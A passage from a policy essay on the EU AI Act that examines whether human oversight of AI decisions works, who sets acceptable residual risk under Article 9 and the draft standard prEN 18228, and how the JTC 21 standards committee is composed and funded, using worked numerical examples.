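| Wrong outputs | 230 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 101 | 44 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 77 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions after oversight | 206 | 146 |

The same people improve the weaker system and make the better one worse. In general, if e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of these that overseers catch and f the share of correct outputs they reject, oversight reduces the number of errors only when

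c × e > f × (1 − e).

If overseers catch 44% of the system's wrong outputs (c) and reject 10% of its correct ones (f), the system must be wrong more than 18.5% of the time for oversight to help. Like a minimum recall, a minimum catch rate would be a bad threshold on its own, because overseers could meet it by rejecting everything.

The calculation also treats every error as equally bad. With the better system, oversight would still be worthwhile if correcting a wrong output did more than about twice as much good as spoiling a correct one did harm. That could easily be true if the wrong outputs were unjustified accusations of fraud and the spoiled ones were justified accusations that the overseers rejected. But somebody has to decide how much worse one error is than the other, as with missed melanomas and needless referrals.

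JTC 21 would make this choice if it wrote a minimum into its standard. Otherwise, each provider would make it. According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), such thresholds are difficult to set because there is no ground truth for "safe enough". More user studies would not remove this difficulty. Ho-Dac and Martinez (2024), in *Contrôle humain de l'Intelligence Artificielle et normalisation technique*, describe the place of humans in AI decisions as both a legal policy choice for states and legislators and a technical choice for those who build and use the systems.

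The technical part could include the test. An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the Act should mandate tests of human oversight. It cites an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. JTC 21 could require providers to plant errors of specified kinds, recruit testers from the profession that will use the system, give them realistic time limits, and report both rates, along with how the same people perform without AI. JTC 21 would not have to set acceptable rates.

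Such tests are expensive. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that providers would need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, might have to repeat the tests after updates or staff changes, and could not easily apply the results to other workplaces. They suggest combining approaches, for example by starting with a checklist and testing with people where its results are unclear. This may be the only option a small company can afford, but the checklist would then need to identify the systems that most need testing.

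### What courts expect of a human reviewer

The Court of Justice has considered human review in two cases under other EU laws. Ligue des droits humains (C-817/19, 2022) concerned the automated screening of airline passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. In 2018 and 2019, individual review found that at least five of every six people flagged by the screening were false matches. The Court upheld the directive behind the system, but only on a strict reading that relies heavily on this review to protect innocent travellers.

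Member states must give the reviewers clear and precise rules, including objective criteria for checking whether a match is justified and whether the automated screening discriminates. Reviewers must keep records, and authorities must, where appropriate, prefer the result of the human review to the automated one. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own assessment criteria without human control. It was concerned that it might be impossible to find out why such a system had flagged a passenger, which would leave the reviewer little basis for checking the match.

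These conditions concern the reviewer's instructions, records and authority, and none of them is numerical. The Court addressed them to states, not to software suppliers. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment lacked this kind of guidance. A technical standard could require a provider to design the system to accommodate such criteria and to show reviewers the reasons for a match. But the Court did not leave it to the people who build the system to decide what counts as a good enough reason to stop a traveller.

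SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023) concerned a woman who was refused a loan after a German credit agency gave the lender a poor score. The agency argued that its customers made the decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. The Court held that calculating the score is such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused loans to applicants with low scores.

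The judges thus looked at the score's actual influence, and a bank employee's formal role did not make the result a human decision. But influence is an incomplete test of oversight under the AI Act. The recruiters and lenders in the 2025 experiment would probably pass it, since they ignored nearly half of the strongest recommendations, yet they let discrimination through. An overseer could also fail it by almost always following a system that is almost always right. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* adds that Article 22 seems to call for a person in each decision, whereas Article 14 can work with a person who monitors the system and steps in when needed. Monitoring by someone who is good at noticing problems may protect people better than having a person sign every file.

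### Design clauses and the appearance of oversight

Clauses on design also affect what people do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A standard that limited the steps needed to override an output would address this directly, and an inspector could check compliance in minutes. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and worked faster when they used a tool that gave citations for its findings.

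The two-person check shows how much a small design choice can matter. Suppose a biometric system produces 1,000 false matches and 200 correct ones, and each reviewer rejects 80% of the false matches and confirms 95% of the correct ones.

| Arrangement | False matches confirmed | Correct matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 200 | 190 |
| Two reviewers, the second copying the first | 200 | 190 |
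| Two reviewers judging independently | 40 | About 180 |

Software that hides the first reviewer's verdict from the second could prevent 160 mistaken identifications but cause about ten missed matches. The gain would be smaller in practice, because faces that look alike to one reviewer often look alike to the other. The draft standard has a clause on the independence of reviewers. Part 1 has a clause on logging who took part in the review, so an authority could later check whether a second person was involved.

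The objection is that a product can have all these features and still lack effective oversight. Langer and colleagues give examples of checklist items: the overseer has been told about automation bias, has received training, and has a stop button. A provider of a mammography system could tick all three, and users might still accept most of the system's wrong suggestions. Adding explanations does not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that a regulator cannot verify the ability to override any better than a client can.

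That last claim is too strong, because a regulator can plant errors and watch what happens. But the objection is serious when providers assess their own systems' compliance. The certificate would help an employer argue that a person made the decision, and the rejected applicant would have to show that this person had no time, authority or reason to disagree with the tool.

The drafters can answer much of the objection by limiting what the standard claims to cover. Its Annex ZA could list the override and stop functions as fully covered and effective oversight as only partly covered. A provider would then gain the presumption of conformity for working override and stop functions, but an authority that doubted whether anyone used them properly would not first have to rebut a presumption that oversight was effective. If the standard also required the provider to keep its test results, the authority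 could test the employer's own staff with the same planted errors and compare their results with the provider's.

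## Acceptable risk and who sets its level

Even attentive overseers miss some of a system's mistakes, so a provider has to decide how much risk may remain when it sells the system. Article 9 of the AI Act governs that decision. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the consolidated text, requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must estimate these risks for normal use and foreseeable misuse, add what it later learns from systems already on the market, and adopt measures against the risks it finds.

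The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". It must then add controls, where appropriate, for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and sometimes training. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be such that it "is judged to be acceptable", but the legislature did not specify who makes that judgment.

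Before selling the system, the provider must also test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are set in advance and "appropriate to the intended purpose". The legislature therefore expected someone to set figures but did not set any itself.

### What "acceptable" leaves open

The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. Suppose one of these systems checks 500,000 recipients for fraud. Of these recipients, 495,000 are honest, and the system wrongly accuses 495 of them a year, or 1 in 1,000. Somebody has to decide whether that risk is low enough.

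The answer may depend on which group is considered. Suppose 300 of the 495 are single parents, and there are 20,000 single parents among the honest recipients. Their risk is 1 in 67, while the risk for other honest recipients is about 1 in 2,400. Article 9 requires the provider to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. It doesn't specify whether a limit should apply to the average recipient or to the group with the highest risk.

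Judging the overall risk also requires a way to compare different kinds of harm. Suppose one design leads to 500 false accusations and 6,000 late payments a year, and another to 800 false accusations and 2,000 late payments. The second design causes 300 more false accusations but 4,000 fewer late payments, so it is safer only if a false accusation is less than about 13 times as bad as a late payment. As with missed melanomas and needless referrals, no test can determine that ratio.

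### How much reduction is enough

The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, argue that this requirement sounds strict but sets an arbitrary limit. A provider can always add another safeguard, and the phrase gives no principle for deciding when to stop.

Their evidence comes from medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to the European version of ISO 14971, the risk management standard, because it let manufacturers weigh the cost of a safeguard. ISO then clarified that in Europe manufacturers had to reduce risks "without there being room for economic considerations". The association of the bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about when manufacturers could stop reducing risks. Some consultants told their clients to keep the cost calculations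 in a separate document. This advice shows how a ban on considering costs can lead manufacturers to hide the weighing, though it does not show how common the practice was.

In practice, manufacturers show that they have reduced risks as far as possible by pointing to the state of the art, which Fraser and Bello y Villarino think roughly means current good practice in industry. For AI, that would largely be the practice of big technology companies. When they wrote, Google had recently announced that it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to accept to keep up with OpenAI. If other providers copy Google, the level of risk it accepts for commercial reasons becomes the legal limit.

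They favour reasonableness instead, a familiar idea in negligence law. A court asks how likely and severe the harm was, what a precaution would have cost, and how much it would have reduced the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of five kilometres per hour would save lives, but few people would call it reasonable.

To see how the criteria differ, suppose an extra data check would prevent 300 of the 495 false accusations and cost €1.5 million a year. If somebody values the harm of each accusation at €2,000, the check would prevent €600,000 of harm.

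| Criterion | Must the provider add the check? |
|---|---|
| Reduce risk as far as possible, whatever the cost | Yes |
| Add a safeguard if it prevents more harm than it costs | No, because €1.5 million is more than €600,000 |
| Add a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate, here more than three times the harm prevented | Yes, because €1.5 million is less than €1.8 million |

The last criterion is a version of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggest it as a compromise because it favours caution without ignoring cost. But the result still depends on two value choices, the €2,000 per accusation and the factor of three. At €1,000, the provider could leave the check out under ALARP too. The advantage of requiring reasonableness is that an authority can see both numbers in the provider's file and dispute them.

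The two scholars accept that this weighing is value-laden and that companies have an interest in resolving doubts in favour of lower costs. They quote the Commission's description of judging society's acceptable level of risk as "an eminently political responsibility". They therefore want people affected by AI systems to have a say, and public regulators to make these judgments or at least guide them.

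The legislature adopted only part of this approach. Parliament had proposed that risks be "reasonably judged" acceptable, with experts and outside stakeholders taking part when relevant. The final Article 9 keeps Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible" but omits the word "reasonably" before "judged" and the role for outside participants. It limits the provider's duties to risks the provider can reasonably reduce, but includes no test for when the remaining risk is low enough.

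Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the ALARP standard ("as low as reasonably practicable") into the final text, so that a provider may stop reducing risk once the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This reading is sensible and makes the article workable, but the wording does not require it. An authority could instead read "technically feasible" to mean that cost is irrelevant, as the Commission once did for medical devices.

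### What the draft standard requires

JTC 21's draft on risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptability but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to the scope of the May 2026 draft, published in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). It could have set these levels, which Teichmann expected standards bodies and regulators to work out over time.

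The committee adapted this sentence from ISO 14971, whose scope contains the same statement about manufacturers of medical devices. The draft defines "objective evidence" as data that support the existence or truth of something. A criterion can be objective in this sense if a tester can check whether the system meets it, no matter how many false accusations it allows.

iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a longer sample of the same draft, defines acceptable risk as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". Yet its table of contents lists the policy for setting the criteria for acceptable risk among the responsibilities of the provider's management. A company's managers would therefore have to determine what society accepts, even though their company has a financial interest in the answer.

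The draft gives them some help. A note recommends consultation so that different views count when a provider defines its criteria, and another definition covers "proxies", such as charities or lawyers who speak for affected groups. One annex deals specifically with criteria for interference with fundamental rights. However, that annex is informative, which in a European standard means it contains guidance and no requirements, so a provider could ignore it and still conform.

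The history of the draft offers modest support for Diver's prediction that committees avoid precision when values conflict. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (February 2026) reported that JTC 21 had finished the draft in December and sent it to the Commission, with a revised scope awaiting approval. The newsletter's summary still said the standard would provide methods for determining whether a provider's measures achieve an acceptable level of risk, but the scope published in May does not mention them. However, no published version contained a figure, so there is no sign that the committee removed one.

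The draft can still change. The German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was open for comments until 11 November 2026. iTeh Standards lists a planned publication date of 30 March 2027, a month after the Commission's current request expires.

The European Commission has intervened on a related value choice, which is whose risk counts. It considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, could support Article 17 on quality management. It told the Ombudsman that it had ruled the standard unsuitable because of fundamental differences in the concept of risk and in the overall aim. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which organisations usually apply to their own objectives. A false accusation then matters mainly if it leads to a lawsuit or bad publicity. If the victims are too poor to sue, the company may face little risk even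 though the harm to them is severe.

By contrast, prEN 18228 does not cover the management of risks that organisations face. CEN and CENELEC were also considering ISO/IEC 42001 for adoption as a European standard, but ETUC notes that they did not intend it to be harmonised under the AI Act.

This refusal shows that the European Commission checks more than whether a document covers every required subject, but not that it would reject a standard for tolerating too much harm. The Commission maintains that it is not allowed to interfere with technical content as long as a standard meets the legal requirements. It also saw the risk management draft before the public enquiry, and the version that went out for comment still let providers set the acceptable levels of risk.

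### Two fraud detectors that both conform

Suppose two providers sell similar systems for detecting benefit fraud, each to an authority with 500,000 recipients, of whom 5,000 commit fraud. Provider A decides that its system may wrongly accuse at most 1 in 1,000 honest recipients a year. Provider B allows 1 in 100 because it wants to catch more fraud. Both providers consult outsiders, record their reasons, and test their systems, and each system only just meets its limit.

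| Results in one year | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest people accused | 495 | 4,950 |
| Fraudsters found | 2,500 of 5,000 | 3,500 of 5,000 |
| Share of accused people who are honest | 17% | 59% |

Provider B's system finds 1,000 more fraudsters but accuses 4,455 more honest people. If each case of fraud costs the authority €3,000, the authority saves €3 million more, or about €670 for each additional person wrongly accused. Some voters would consider this a scandal, and others might accept it if an accusation meant only a polite request for a document. Both groups can see the same table, so they would be disagreeing about how to treat honest people.

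Both providers can conform to a standard that requires objective criteria but doesn't set the level of acceptable risk. The draft's general requirements for those criteria may exclude extreme choices, but narrowing the range to a single figure would contradict the draft's scope.

Article 9 does not clearly exclude Provider B either. Provider B could match Provider A's rate by flagging fewer people, which is technically feasible. But if Article 9 required every technically feasible reduction, Provider A would also have to flag fewer people, until its system flagged nobody and found no fraud. "Technically feasible" must therefore mean feasible while keeping the system useful, and the Act does not define how useful it must remain. The state of the art does not determine this level, because both providers may use the same technology with different settings.

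Voters can have some indirect control over the level of risk when the buyer is a public authority. Providers must tell buyers how accurate a system is, so a city council could demand Provider A's limit when it invites bids. The choice would then be made by councillors whom voters can remove. This is a good defence of the arrangement where the council knows that it is making the choice. But an authority under pressure to save money may prefer Provider B's system, and the people that system wrongly accuses are a small group with little influence over the purchase. Voters lack even this indirect control when the buyer is a private company, such as a bank or an employer.

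If the Commission cites the standard, and the standard's Annex ZA lists the duty to reach an acceptable risk as covered, both providers will also gain the presumption of conformity. An authority that finds 1 in 100 intolerable could still rebut the presumption or use Article 82, but neither the Act nor the standard sets a limit for it to apply.

### Medical devices and industrial safety

Medical device manufacturers normally set the level of acceptable risk themselves. Under ISO 14971, one insulin pump manufacturer may tolerate a slightly higher failure rate than another. The draft standard prEN 18228 takes the same approach, and anyone who regards this as an abdication by the standards body has to explain why it is acceptable for pumps.

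This is partly because patients both bear a pump's risks and receive its benefits. EU law on medical devices accordingly defines reducing risk "as far as possible" as reducing it without worsening the ratio of benefit to risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with electric current. Lowering its power below the effective level would prevent some burns but make it useless to the surgeon, so the law does not require this. They note that the Commission left the definition out of its AI proposal, and the final Article 9 does not contain it either. The definition would also be hard to apply to a fraud detector, because the authority and taxpayers benefit while honest recipients bear the risk of false accusations.

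The checks differ too. An outside body examines the risk file of most medical devices that could seriously injure someone, and it sees how competing manufacturers set their limits. The provider of a benefit-fraud system assesses its own compliance, so perhaps nobody will compare Provider A's limit with Provider B's before both systems are in use.

In industrial safety, a public authority has published figures for how much risk is tolerable. After the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The Executive did so in 1988, and in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) it set general limits on a person's yearly risk of death.

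| Yearly risk of death | Deaths among 100,000 people exposed | Meaning in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | Upper limit of what is tolerable for workers |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | Upper limit for members of the public exposed to a risk for society's benefit |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | Broadly acceptable for both |

Between the upper limits and the broadly acceptable level, companies must reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. The authority also suggested that an accident killing 50 or more people at once would be intolerable if it was likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. It presented all these figures as guidelines, to be used with common sense.

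The guidelines show that a public body can publish a level, set it differently for different groups and still leave the engineering to companies. The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers, who have at least some choice about the risk and earn wages for taking it. This value judgment is made in public, so critics can attack it. With the fraud detectors, critics would first have to discover that Provider B had chosen 1 in 100.

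Teichmann compares the three bands with the AI Act's categories: banned systems are like intolerable risks, high-risk systems like risks that companies must reduce, and most other systems like broadly acceptable risks. The comparison explains the Act's structure but cannot replace the figures, because the British bands depend on the likelihood of death, whereas the Act's categories depend mainly on a system's purpose. A very accurate fraud detector and a very bad one are both high-risk, and the category alone does not show when the bad one becomes intolerable.

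### Why rights are harder to put into figures

The British figures put a number on the risk of death, and the right to life is as fundamental as any. Any objection to putting a number on a fundamental right would therefore apply to these figures too. The risk of violating a right cannot be exactly zero, even if the law treats that right as absolute. An asylum tool may mistakenly help to send someone back to torture, and so may a human official working without one. Authorities that decide asylum claims therefore accept some risk of such a mistake, even if they never state it.

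Harm to rights is harder to measure than deaths, which are easy to count and compare. According to iTeh Standards, harm in prEN 18228 includes any interference with a fundamental right, even one that causes no detriment and that the victim never notices, such as covert surveillance. A note adds that severity need not be a number. A provider can count how often its system reads private messages, but the count does not show how serious each reading is.

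An engineer multiplies the probability of harm by its severity and asks whether the result is low enough, whereas a lawyer asks whether an interference with a right was sufficiently justified. By the draft's definitions, the law permits interference with a "qualified" right, such as privacy, under certain conditions, but never with an absolute right. A search of someone's bank records may be lawful if the investigator has good grounds for suspicion and unlawful if the investigator is merely curious, even if such searches are equally frequent and have the same effects on the person.

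A low error rate may not satisfy the individual either. A recipient whom Provider A's system wrongly accuses can reasonably want to know why the authority suspected her, and learning that this happens to only 1 in 1,000 people does not explain it. The family of a worker killed in an accident would also want an explanation, but the recipient's case differs because a public authority has accused her of wrongdoing.

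Courts routinely weigh rights. They decide whether a newspaper's freedom outweighs a politician's privacy, and the money they award for discrimination gives at least a rough scale of severity. The European Commission weighs rights too. Its *Revised operational guidance on taking account of fundamental rights* (2025) requires staff to gather evidence on whether a planned limit on a right is necessary and proportionate, and to assess whether less intrusive alternatives exist.

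This reply is correct that rights can be weighed, and it gives providers a better method than multiplying made-up scores. Provider B could ask whether a less intrusive system would find nearly as much fraud. If adding a new data source cut false accusations from 4,950 to 1,000 and the system still found 3,400 fraudsters, Provider B would find it hard to justify rejecting that source.

But the reply does not show that providers may make the final choice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that judges have the constitutional legitimacy to trade rights against each other, and that even they find it difficult. Judges hear both sides and usually decide about something that has already happened, whereas a provider sets its limit before any accusation, for thousands of people it will never meet, and has a financial interest in the result. Damages are also a poor guide to what is acceptable,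 because a court that awards €5,000 for discrimination has not decided that a company may discriminate if it pays that amount.

Published numerical limits therefore suit some risks to rights better than others. False accusations by a fraud detector can be counted, so an authority could publish an upper limit for them, with a separate limit for the group at greatest risk. A numerical limit for covert surveillance would make much less sense, because whether surveillance is lawful depends heavily on the reasons for it in each case.

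### Acceptance criteria for general-purpose models

The EU uses a similar approach for the most capable general-purpose models, which may pose "systemic" risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice commit to defining their own criteria for accepting these risks. For each risk, they normally set measurable tiers based on what a model can do, explain why the tiers are appropriate, and add a safety margin. They also commit to using their criteria to decide whether to keep developing or offering a model.

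The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires developers to assign four responsibilities within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This division can stop a product team from approving its own model unchecked, but all four responsibilities belong to the developer.

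There are good reasons to let developers propose the criteria. They know their models best, the science is young, and a fixed limit could soon be outdated. Only a few companies build such models, so the Commission's AI Office can compare their criteria directly, which it could hardly do for the many providers of high-risk systems. Following the code also gives developers no presumption of conformity.

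But systemic risks fall on people who never chose the model or its developer, and the risks from different developers add up. Suppose ten developers each set a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the yearly chance that their model contributes to an attack killing at least 50 people. If every developer is exactly at its limit and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such attack is about 1 in 100 a year. The British guidelines treat the risk of an accident on that scale at a single industrial site as intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Each developer's limit is five times that threshold, and the combined risk is about 50 times the threshold.

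## Whether procedure, participation and review can stand in for a political decision

Under both the draft standard on risk management and the code of practice for general-purpose models, companies set the acceptable level of risk themselves, as long as they follow a prescribed procedure. Defenders of standardisation can therefore reply to the objection that standards bodies have no authority to make value choices by arguing that a committee that only prescribes a procedure does not decide how much risk is acceptable. They can add that trade unions and consumer groups help to write the procedure and that the Commission reviews it.

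Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, doubts that standards bodies have either the expertise or the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. A committee can gain expertise by inviting a discrimination lawyer, but legitimacy is harder to gain. A surgeon may know more about kidneys than anyone else in the hospital, but that doesn't entitle the surgeon to decide whether young patients should receive donated organs before old ones. Procedure, participation and review may all give a committee better information, but they would resolve the doubt about legitimacy only if they also gave somebody the right to decide.

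### How the quality management standard passed

EN 18286 and the article it supports require a provider's quality management system to cover matters such as testing, data management and serious incident reporting, and to state which managers and staff are responsible for them. A provider can do all this and still set a very lenient limit on its system's errors.

ETUC reported that even this procedural standard failed its first vote, at the public enquiry that closed in January 2026. Too few national standards bodies voted for the draft, and those that did represented too small a share of the population. The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed a response to each, and JTC 21 set aside five days in London in March for requests to reconsider those responses. CEN and CENELEC adopted a revised text in July, and the Commission cited it in October.

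National bodies can therefore stop a draft and force the committee to work on it again. The number of comments does not show what they were about, and many may have concerned wording or paperwork. Anyone with both the enquiry draft and the published standard could compare them to see how much the objections changed the text.

One earlier dispute over quality management did involve a value choice, because a committee that writes only procedures still has to decide which risks those procedures are for. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that large American technology companies pushed JTC 21 to use the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. One of the committee's experts said that the standard's definition of risk would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights". The dispute delayed the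 work by more than a year, and the experts eventually went through the international text line by line and departed from it where the AI Act required something different.

JTC 21 has mostly avoided harder choices, such as how much risk is acceptable. Gornet found no AI standard that sets a minimum level of performance, and observes that drafters tend to avoid difficult normative decisions. Sebastian Hallensleben, then the committee's chair, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus more on process than on outcomes, and that this can make an outcome harder to enforce.

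### Where the choice goes

Systems that detect cheating in exams are high-risk under the AI Act. Suppose the provider of one follows every procedure, and its managers decide that the system may wrongly flag 2% of honest exams. A university uses the system for 40,000 exams a year, 39,000 of them honest. At the 2% limit, it wrongly flags 780 exams a year. The table goes through the people who could question that limit.

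| Who | What they look at | What they can do about the 2% | To whom they answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's managers | Test results, costs and customers' wishes | Change it at any time | The company's owners |
| The provider's own assessor | Whether the managers set a limit, gave reasons and tested the system against it | Advise the managers | The managers |
| The market surveillance authority | The file and the system, often after a complaint | Order a correction if it considers the limit unlawful or the risk too high | The government and the courts |
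| A court | The dispute before it | Rule on the limit if the case depends on it | Higher courts |

The people with the least public accountability make the choice first, and it may take years to reach a public body. If the first ruling comes after three years, the system will have wrongly flagged 2,340 exams at this university alone. A judge who hears a student's appeal against a failed exam may never consider the limit, because the case depends on whether that student cheated.

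A defender can reply that negligence law works the same way, since companies decide how careful to be and courts judge them afterwards. This is a fair reply for exams, because an accused student knows about the accusation and has a reason to complain. It is weaker for recruitment, where applicants may never learn that they were rejected because of software.

Procedural clauses are still useful because they force managers to choose a limit knowingly and sign off on it. But Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company can tick all the boxes while the harm remains. A careful procedure also does not give the provider's managers any right to decide for the students.

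### Letting users choose from published results

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt describe three pathways for AI standards. In one, a standards body answers the hard normative questions itself, which raises the problem of democratic legitimacy. In another, it looks for an existing consensus and records it. They found that one major standards body had usually done this, but warn that it can create a false sense of safety and leaves unsettled questions to developers and users. Davis and Schmidt report a similar dilemma and add that consensus on bias may be impossible, because the participants have different interests and the methods for measuring and reducing bias are far from settled.

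The third pathway, which the three scholars favour, is "ethical disclosure by default". A standard would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, and people closer to the system's use would make the ethical decision after seeing the results. For the exam system, the provider might have to publish a table like this invented one.

| Setting | Honest exams flagged, out of 39,000 | Exams with cheating flagged, out of 1,000 |
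|---|---|---|
| Strict | 780 (2%) | 800 |
| Medium | 195 (0.5%) | 650 |
| Lenient | 39 (0.1%) | 400 |

The university's senate could then compare the settings. Moving from strict to medium would spare 585 honest exams and miss 150 more cases of cheating. The senate has a better claim to make this choice than the provider or JTC 21, because it already makes the university's exam rules and, in this example, includes elected students whom other students can vote out.

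The proposal depends on such a body existing. An employer buying a recruitment tool could study a similar table and choose the setting that saves it the most money, and applicants would have no vote. Public reporting would help them a little, since trade unions and journalists could see which setting the employer had rejected.

The committee would also decide what the table must contain. The system might more often flag students who look away from the screen because of a disability. If the standard did not require separate results for them, the senate would never see the problem. A university can also choose only among lawful settings, so a senate vote cannot make the strict setting legal if it discriminates against disabled students.

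Public reporting would go beyond Article 13 of the Act, which covers the information that providers give to deployers. A provider with embarrassing results could avoid publishing them by not following the standard. The legislature could prevent this by making publication compulsory.

Disclosure by default is the best of the procedural answers because it gives information to people who may already have authority, rather than treating the procedure as a source of authority. For recruitment, credit and policing, somebody still has to identify those people, and a technical committee has no better claim to appoint them than to set the limit itself.

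### Who sits on the committee

If the committee does make value choices, its defenders can argue that its members represent the people concerned. Nobody has published a complete list of members and their employers, and two incomplete counts have given opposite impressions. The CEN and CENELEC code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else took part or whom they work for, and the committee's online platform shows no affiliation except the national standards body that appointed each expert, according to the European Commission.

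| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21's own survey |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published in January 2025 | Spring 2025 |
| People covered | 143 people whom it found online, mostly on LinkedIn | 146 replies from 195 eligible members and observers |
| Source of the affiliation | Profiles, posts and other web pages | The participants' own answers |
| Result | 55% from companies and consultancies | More than half from civil society, public authorities and academia, or independent |
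| Main weakness | Misses people who do not mention the committee online | Misses the 49 who did not reply |

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 54 people from companies, 24 from consultancies, 23 from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The other 29, a fifth of the total, belonged to none of these groups. The organisation could not confirm everyone's membership and accepted that the real numbers would differ, but it saw no reason to assume that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention their role. This is doubtful, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has much more reason than a civil servant to advertise a seat on the committee.

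ETUC, whose representative chairs the group behind the survey, cautions that the answers may not be fully representative of the committee. "More than half" of 146 means at least 74 people, so at most 72 of those who replied came from industry. If all 49 people who did not reply also came from industry, its share would be 121 out of 195, or 62%. The 78 people from industry whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted would make up about 39% of a committee of 200, even if it missed no one else from industry. Both counts could therefore fit any industry share between roughly 39% and 62%, so neither shows who has the majority.

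The two counts may also classify consultants differently. Someone who runs a one-person consultancy could reasonably tick "independent" in a survey, while Corporate Europe Observatory counts consultancies as industry. Without consultancies, companies' share of its sample falls from 55% to 38%. It includes them because consultants don't have to reveal their clients, and its sources suggested that large companies pay some consultants to speak in countries where those companies have no office. Requiring consultants to name their clients would do more to settle the dispute than another survey.

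In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), written before the survey, the European Commission acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of the membership. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it cited the survey's finding that the other groups made up more than half, but added that it held no official statistics.

### Votes, money and time

Headcounts of the experts on JTC 21 matter less than they seem to, because national standards bodies, not the experts, cast the formal votes on its drafts, after consulting committees in their own countries. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch committees on AI. Civil society accounted for 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 members of the British one. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several national committees.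 One expert recalled people from seven countries, all with the same line manager, raising their hands in apparent agreement.

These accounts come partly from anonymous sources with grievances, and a large company's experts may agree because they are right. But the formal rules give companies with many offices more routes to a vote. Weighting votes by population does not correct this, because the French body's vote counts for tens of millions of people, most of whom have never heard of the committee that decided how to cast it.

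Four European organisations have a guaranteed place in the process but no vote. They represent small businesses (SBS), consumers (ANEC), environmental groups (ECOS) and workers (ETUC). The European Commission pays them the following average amounts each year for their standards work in all fields, not just AI.

| Organisation | Average EU funding per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|
| SBS | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
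| ANEC | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | €366,000 | Leads the group on inclusiveness |

SBS has more influence than its lack of a vote suggests, because it leads the working group drafting the standard on acceptable risk. The leader of a working group runs the meetings in which experts settle most of the text. Small businesses may be a useful counterweight to large ones, but many of them also develop AI systems and would have to pay for stricter limits.

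Time can limit participation as much as money. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting members' feedback while taking part in the meetings is a full-time job. An officer of one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that in October 2025 the boards of the two standards bodies adopted exceptional measures to speed up the AI standards, while confirming their commitment to inclusive standards. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the committee's new calendar set strict time limits for dealing with comments. A company with a standards department can meet a short deadline more easily than a charity that first has to consult its members.

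The European Commission defends industry's role on the grounds that drafters need to know how AI systems work and that companies are the main users of the finished standards. It also rejects applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, arguing that this would exclude every company that sells AI systems and deprive the committee of their knowledge.

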